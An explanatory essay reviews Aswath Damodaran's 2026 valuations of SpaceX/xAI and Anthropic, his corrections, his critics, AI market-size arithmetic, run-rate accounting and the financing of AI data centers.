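SpaceX sells rocket launches and Starlink internet connections, and it had also acquired xAI, an AI company. When SpaceX prepared to sell shares to the public in 2026, investors therefore had to value its AI business as well as its rocket business.

Damodaran first valued SpaceX in April, using leaked figures. AllMind AI's *Is the SpaceX IPO Overpriced?* gave his estimate as $1.22 trillion, about 30% below the $1.75 trillion or more that the company hoped for. He assumed that the cost of capital would be 8% and that revenue would grow about twentyfold, from less than $16 billion to $320 billion. He also assumed that about half of that revenue would be left after running costs, a margin that few companies of any size achieve.

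SpaceX published its prospectus on 20 May, and on 4 June Damodaran (2026) checked his estimates against it in *Revisiting the SpaceX Valuation*. His revenue estimates for launches and Starlink were close, but xAI's revenue was much higher than he had thought. He had expected an operating loss of $2 billion for 2025, and the actual loss was $2.57 billion. After interest, the loss was about $5 billion. He had also left out $22.9 billion of debt, though this hardly mattered because the company held $24.7 billion in cash.

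His biggest error was in the number of shares, which he had estimated at 2,467 million. The prospectus listed 12,535 million. With the company valued at $1.22 trillion, the higher count reduces the value of each share from about $495 to about $97. An investor who compared the old value per share with the offering price would have been willing to pay far too much.

Cape Fear Advisors' *SpaceX, Adding It Up* found a different problem. In both April and June, Damodaran left his spreadsheet's input for the chance of failure at zero. He had given Uber a 10% chance of failure in 2014. Using the same figure for SpaceX, and assuming shareholders would get nothing if it failed, would reduce his estimate of its value by about $122 billion. SpaceX is much better established than Uber was, but it was losing money and planning to spend heavily, and zero is hard to defend for any company in that position.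 The correction would still be small compared with the uncertainty about revenue.

In another June post he wrote about adding companies like SpaceX to stock indexes. Index funds have to buy whatever joins the index they follow, so adding a company affects people who never chose to invest in AI.

### The lenders behind the data centers

In June, Damodaran criticized those who were financing CoreWeave, a company that builds data centers and leases them out for AI. Shareholders can get rich if an AI story comes true, but lenders can't. Benzinga (2026) reported his remarks on the credit podcast *Fixed + Floating*, where he asked, "Who are these lunatics who are lending money to the data centers?" He said they had based their terms on the story told to shareholders when they should have looked at the company's current cash flow. He directed much of this at private credit funds, which lend to companies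 directly, and called their managers sheep.

If a fund lends $100 for a year at 10%, it gets back at most $110, however well the borrower does. If there is a one-in-ten chance that the borrower fails and repays only $50, the expected repayment is $104, and the expected return is 4%. A more exciting story about AI raises the value of the borrower's shares but doesn't increase the $110 the fund is owed.

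The lenders can answer that AI companies lease data centers for long periods, so some of the future revenue is already under contract. But the tenants must be able to pay, and many of them are young companies that depend on the same expectations about AI.

### Can AI replace its own customers?

Also in June, Damodaran argued that AI could become a $10 trillion to $15 trillion market only by replacing workers. He later put revenue from AI products at about $250 billion a year in November 2026, so reaching even the lower figure would require fortyfold growth. He saw a problem with replacing workers, because they are also customers, and if they lose their wages to AI, they can't afford the products that companies make with it.

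Prior reported a more extreme version of the argument, in which AI valuations of around $26 trillion would require eliminating about half of the world's white-collar jobs. Damodaran thought that the economy would be more stable if AI helped people work instead of replacing them, but that AI companies would then be worth much less than investors were paying.

Economists usually reply that automation moves income around without making it disappear. Suppose a company spends $100 million a year on wages and replaces its workers with AI that costs $40 million. Of the $100 million the workers lose, $40 million goes to the AI supplier and $60 million goes to the company's owners as profit or to its customers as lower prices. Total income is unchanged, so total spending falls only if the people who gain the money spend less of it than the workers did. Wealthy owners probably would spend less on ordinary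 goods, but they might invest the rest, which is also spending.

Damodaran had made part of this reply himself in 2023, when he argued that if every company uses AI to cut costs, competition will force them all to lower prices, and they will end up less profitable as a group. "If everyone has it, no one does," he wrote. Lower prices would let people buy more with the wages that remain, which weakens his claim that AI would run out of customers.

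But they would not help someone with no wages, and a sudden wave of layoffs could cause a recession long before prices adjusted. Kashyap's doubt about how fast large organizations can change is therefore relevant here too. A $10 trillion AI market could find enough buyers if the change took decades and the gains spread widely, but the companies Damodaran was valuing in 2026 needed the revenue much sooner.

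## Valuing AI companies, August to December 2026

In an interview in early August 2026, Damodaran warned that the AI boom had peaked. He thought a general fall in AI shares would hit small AI companies hardest, according to 东方财富网's *“估值院长”向AI开炮* (2026), a Chinese news report. The warning came early for the market as a whole. Listed American companies gained $2.5 trillion in value in September, almost $1.5 trillion of it in technology.

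### AI as a business

Later in August, Damodaran published his first overview of AI as a business. He wrote that AI had reached its "bar mitzvah moment", the point at which investors stop paying for a young industry's promises and expect a working business. *A value investor’s framework for AI*, a summary from an Australian investment firm, gives his figures. Six companies, including Microsoft and Amazon, had committed more than $1.73 trillion to data centers and computing capacity, while annual sales of AI products were still below $250 billion.

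He began with the size of the market, a number he thought founders and bankers had learned to manipulate. In the slides for the post, *Change is easy, making money off change is difficult!*, he wrote that bankers had estimated a total market of $22 trillion for xAI, which he called "more hallucination than estimate". Anthropic, which makes the AI system Claude, was using an even larger figure, $30 trillion. Fortune's *Anthropic wants investors to believe its market is worth $30 trillion* (2026) compared that number with world output of about $120 trillion a year.

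Damodaran started instead from what companies already spend. Listed companies worldwide had operating costs of about $65 trillion in 2025, and American workers earned about $13 trillion in pay and benefits. AI can't replace rubber or wheat, so its revenue would come mainly from money now spent on labor. He estimated a market of less than $1 trillion a year if AI remains a basic tool in a few industries, and more than $10 trillion if it replaces workers widely around the world. Highly paid knowledge workers earn about half of all American pay, which supports the higher estimate. But software, finance and the other industries most open to AI account for less than a fifth of operating costs worldwide.

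A large market doesn't guarantee profits. A traditional software company can serve one more customer at almost no cost, but every answer from an AI system uses chips and electricity. If a customer pays $20 a month and uses computing that costs $50, the company loses $30. AI companies have therefore begun to charge by use, which protects them from losses on heavy users but may lead customers to use AI less. Damodaran expected the cost of basic AI products to keep falling. He was less hopeful about the most powerful ones, since each improvement may need more computing.

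He also expected the companies with the lowest costs to win in basic AI. In premium AI, he expected the winners to be companies with better technology and those whose products rely on a client's private data, which makes them hard to replace. He thought star researchers would matter less as the industry matured, but investors clearly still valued them. Alphabet lost 5.4% of its market value, more than $100 billion, when its AI scientist Jeff Dean left in 2026. Damodaran doubted that talk of virtue would help any company for long, and wrote that clients would judge AI companies by their behavior more than by "the philosophical treatises that they publish".

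### The revenue behind a $2 trillion price

Damodaran then worked backwards from a price to the revenue that would justify it. Anthropic was preparing to go public at a rumored value of $2 trillion. An investor who pays that and wants 10% a year needs the company to be worth about $5.2 trillion in ten years, if it pays out nothing in the meantime. Damodaran calculated that Anthropic would need nearly $1.2 trillion in annual revenue by then. He assumed an after-tax operating margin of 30%, which gives a profit of about $360 billion, so the company would be valued at about 14 times its profit.

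If the market took fifteen years to mature, Anthropic would need almost $2 trillion of revenue, because the investor would have waited five more years for a return.

He repeated the exercise for all AI product companies together, using a combined price of $5 trillion and a margin of 20%. To justify that price, they would need $5 trillion of revenue in ten years, about twenty times what they had in 2026, or more than $8 trillion in fifteen. Both figures are within his range for the total market but far above what he thought AI could earn if it served only as a tool. Investors were therefore already paying for much of the job replacement he had worried about in June.

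### Higher earnings, less cash

In September 2026 the yield on ten-year US government bonds rose from 4.75% to 5.29%, one of the largest monthly increases since 1962. Share prices held up, although higher interest rates normally push them down. In his 8 October post, *Stock Prices, Earnings and Cashflows* (2026), Damodaran attributed this to unexpectedly high earnings. His estimate of the equity risk premium fell from 4.23% in January to 3.70%.

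Spending on AI was raising those earnings while draining cash from the companies doing the spending. Suppose a company building a data center pays a chipmaker $100 billion for chips that cost $40 billion to make and will last five years. The chipmaker immediately reports a $60 billion profit. The builder spreads its cost over five years, so it reports a $20 billion expense in the first year. Their combined earnings rise by $40 billion that year, even though $40 billion of cash has left the two companies.

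The builder still has to report the other $80 billion. Over the five years, the two companies lose $40 billion between them, unless customers pay enough to use the chips to cover the loss. The combined gain also depends on how long the chips last. If they lasted two years, the builder's first expense would be $50 billion and the gain would shrink to $10 billion.

### Run rates

Private AI companies rarely published full accounts, so investors followed their run rates, which scale recent revenue up to a full year. *An update on AI's most important number* (You and Bye, 2026) reported that Anthropic's run rate rose from $9 billion at the end of 2025 to $65 billion by the end of July 2026.

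A run rate can be much higher than actual revenue. In *万亿估值背后的“数字口径游戏”*, an article based on Bloomberg's reporting, 董静 (Dong Jing) writes that Anthropic's 2025 revenue was about $4.6 billion, half its run rate at the end of the year. An investor willing to pay 20 times revenue would value the company at $92 billion using actual revenue and $180 billion using the run rate. Fast growth alone can produce this gap, because a company growing that quickly earns much less in January than in December. But the higher valuation is right only if sales continue at their latest rate.

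The run rates of Anthropic and OpenAI were also hard to compare because Anthropic counted everything customers paid for its products through cloud companies such as Amazon, while OpenAI counted only its own share of sales made through partners such as Microsoft. If a customer spends $100 and the partner keeps $20, Anthropic's method gives $100 of revenue and OpenAI's gives $80. Damodaran considered either method acceptable if a company used it consistently. He thought the argument distracted investors from asking how much real revenue these companies needed to cover their costs and justify prices above $1 trillion.

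In another October post he predicted that investors would price the two companies using run rates instead of valuing them. Outlook Business' *Anthropic's IPO valuation to rest on $190-200 bn revenue bet for 2028* illustrates this with its comparisons. Palantir, which sells data and AI software, traded at 53 times its expected 2026 revenue, and SpaceX at 41.6 times. Those multiples can show that Anthropic is cheap next to SpaceX, but both could still be overpriced.

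### The Anthropic valuation

Anthropic filed its prospectus on 26 October, and Damodaran responded two days later in *The Anthropic Prospectus Arrives* (2026). He compared valuing the company to reading a gifted kindergartner's report card and deciding how much to save for college, according to a Chinese news report, 金融界's *“幼儿园小朋友”要冲万亿营收？* (2026).

Anthropic had revenue of about $16.3 billion in the first half of 2026, up from $1.2 billion a year earlier, and 1,900 customers were spending more than $1 million a year. Computing costs had fallen from more than 250% of quarterly revenue to 48%. The company reported a net loss of about $80 billion for the half-year, but $72 billion of that was an accounting charge that used no cash. Damodaran put the operating loss excluding that charge at just over $8 billion, and Anthropic said it had since made an operating profit.

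Damodaran was more concerned about the third quarter, when Anthropic's growth slowed as OpenAI gained market share, computing capacity ran short and some businesses switched to cheaper open models. Revenue that quarter was $16.8 billion, an annual rate of about $67 billion, which was barely more than the run rate reported for July. Five customers supplied a quarter of revenue. Anthropic had also committed to spend hundreds of billions of dollars on computing.

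Damodaran valued the company at $1.48 trillion. He assumed that revenue would approach $1 trillion in 2036 with an operating margin of 27.5%, leaving about $275 billion of operating income before tax. At his 9.74% cost of capital, a dollar received in 2036 is worth about 39 cents today. The table applies the same margin and cost of capital to his worst and best cases for revenue.

| Damodaran's case | Revenue in 2036 | Operating income at a 27.5% margin | That year's income in today's money |
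|---|---|---|---|
| Worst | $200 billion | $55 billion | $22 billion |
| Main | $1 trillion | $275 billion | $109 billion |
| Best | $1.5 trillion | $413 billion | $163 billion |

Most of the $1.48 trillion has to come from cash that will arrive even later. If all of it did, Anthropic would need to be worth about $3.75 trillion in 2036, or nearly 14 times its operating income. If the company's value were proportional to its revenue, it would be worth about $300 billion in the worst case and about $2.2 trillion in the best. Justifying the rumored price of $2 trillion therefore required something close to Damodaran's best case.

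Damodaran's sales-to-capital ratio of 3 means Anthropic could add about $930 billion of yearly revenue by investing roughly $310 billion. That investment seems low beside the more than $600 billion of computing contracts Anthropic had already signed, but much of the contract spending will count as a running cost and reduce the margin instead, because Anthropic gets much of its computing power from other companies. If computing still took 48% of revenue in 2036, all other costs could take no more than 24.5% of revenue for the company to reach his margin. He was relying on computing costs to keep falling as a share of revenue, or on Anthropic to spend very little on everything else.

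### Votes and the public benefit

Damodaran strongly disliked the way Anthropic divides control, and joked that its voting arrangements would make even Kim Jong Un feel outdone. The company has five classes of shares, and its founders hold 50.1% of the votes, which he said leaves public shareholders with no influence. He also objected to Anthropic's status as a public benefit corporation, which in his view gives managers legal permission to do almost anything with investors' money.

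InterCapital's *Meet the father of Claude* explains that the law requires a public benefit corporation to pursue a stated public benefit alongside its ordinary business aims. Anthropic also has a Long-Term Benefit Trust, an independent five-person body with a special class of shares and a growing right to elect directors. The trustees are meant to safeguard the public interest, according to the International Bar Association's *Artificial intelligence IPOs shift the paradigm*. The reasoning is that a company building powerful AI may sometimes have to give up profit, and ordinary shareholders might vote to stop it from doing so.

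Damodaran's description of the legal status is exaggerated, because the directors still have to consider shareholders' financial interests. His objection to the votes is harder to answer. The trust exists to protect the public from shareholders, but majority voting power also protects the founders from everyone else, so an investor who thinks they are running the company badly can only sell.

### The share sale and the critics

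On 10 November Anthropic proposed to sell 825 million shares at $70 to $78 each. Singh explained in *Is Anthropic Worth $1 Trillion—or $1.3 Trillion?* that the company would be worth about $1.02 trillion at the top of that range, or as much as $1.4 trillion including options and other rights to future shares. The updated prospectus also reported a higher total for computing and infrastructure commitments, $900.9 billion.

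By about 22 November the shares were trading at $88.91, according to InTickers' *Anthropic, PBC (ANT) Stock Analysis*. By Damodaran's estimate they were slightly expensive, but this depends on the share count, which had also been his largest error with SpaceX. Dividing $1.48 trillion by the 13.09 billion shares expected after the sale gives $113 a share. Including the options and other rights lowers that to about $83, which is more accurate because employees will eventually claim part of the company's value.

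In *Anthropic at $1.4 Trillion?*, Ludovic Phalippou (2026), a finance professor at Oxford, criticized academics who value Anthropic by discounting its distant cash flows, though he did not name Damodaran. He offered his own valuation of "under $1 billion" without a model. He thought forecasts could work for a mature electricity company, but not in an industry where the leader can change within months. In March 2026, only 22 points separated the top four companies in a popular ranking of AI models, from Anthropic at 1,503 to OpenAI at 1,481. Customers can also move their saved information from Claude to a rival, although replacing a system built into a large company's work is much harder.

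The figure of less than $1 billion is a provocation, since Anthropic held more than $110 billion in cash. Phalippou also underestimated the revenue the company would need to justify a $1.4 trillion price. He calculated that it would need about $56 billion of yearly profit at 25 times earnings, which would take $280 billion of revenue at a 20% net margin. He did not account for the time needed to reach that profit. If it takes ten years and investors want a return of 10% a year, the same method requires about $726 billion of revenue.

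The research firm New Constructs did use a model to value Anthropic's shares. Its lowest value was $144 billion, according to Dina (2026) in *Research firm calls Anthropic the ‘most ridiculous IPO of 2026’*, and assumed that revenue would grow 20% a year from 2028. With growth of 36%, the value was $1.1 trillion, much closer to Damodaran's. The firm also calculated that a $2 trillion price would require $358 billion of after-tax operating profit in 2035, almost exactly what Damodaran's August calculation implied. But it assumed a margin of 10% where he had assumed 30%, so the revenue required was $3.6 trillion instead of his $1.2 trillion.

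Other analysts were far more optimistic than he was. SemiAnalysis wrote in *Anthropic 3Q26 profit over $1B* that Anthropic could become the first $6 trillion company.

Damodaran had expected both sides to call him "hopelessly wrong". He answered that an AI company's value depends on how large an investor thinks the market will be and how much of it the company will win, so readers should choose their own story and change his inputs to match. This is a good reply to New Constructs, because anyone can see which assumptions separate the two valuations. It doesn't fully answer Phalippou, who wanted to know what evidence makes one story more likely than another. Damodaran estimated that revenue in 2036 could be a fifth of his main forecast or one and a half times it.

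### Four kinds of AI company

On Thursday 5 November, the technology-heavy Nasdaq index fell by almost 6% and the S&P 500 by 4%. Damodaran had expected turbulence, but not so soon. In his post of 9 November, he argued that investors should stop treating AI companies as one group, and sorted them by how they make money.

| Group | Examples | Where the money comes from |
|---|---|---|
| Suppliers | Nvidia, makers of electrical equipment, power companies | Builders buying what they need for data centers |
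| Builders | Alphabet, Amazon, Meta, Microsoft, Oracle, CoreWeave | Product firms leasing the data centers |
| Product firms | Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceX, Palantir | Customers paying for AI products and services |
| Customers | Businesses and individuals | Their own work and sales |

Each group's spending is the revenue of the group above it in the table. Anthropic's $900.9 billion of commitments are a future cost to it and future revenue for the companies that provide its computing. Suppliers get paid first, while the data centers are still being built. Builders wait for the lease payments, and product firms need enough customers to cover those payments. Damodaran said the system depended on the last group, whose spending had to grow from about $250 billion a year into the trillions.

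Rising spending benefited companies across the AI industry for a while, but Damodaran expected their fortunes to diverge. If Microsoft postpones a data center, it keeps its cash and Nvidia loses a sale. If Anthropic negotiates a cheaper lease, its margin improves and the builder earns less. Cheaper chips would hurt Nvidia and help almost everyone else. If too many data centers compete for the same tenants, a builder could do badly even while AI itself succeeds.

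He admitted that the scheme might be too simple, because some companies belong in more than one group. Alphabet, for example, builds data centers and also sells its own AI products. An analyst would have to value those businesses separately, because a fall in lease prices would hurt the data center business and help the AI products business.

Soon afterwards, Nvidia's board asked its chief executive, Jensen Huang, to step down. Damodaran argued in *The Cost of Human Frailty* (2026), published on 19 November, that a change of chief executive affects a company's value only if it affects cash flow or risk. It usually matters most at young companies and those in transition, and less at companies with secure, long-standing advantages. A new chief executive who slowed long-term growth would lower the company's value, but if growth and risk stayed the same, so would the value, even if the share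 price moved. Nvidia reinstated Huang on 23 November, as NPR reported in *Trump claims credit as Jensen Huang returns to Nvidia* (2026).
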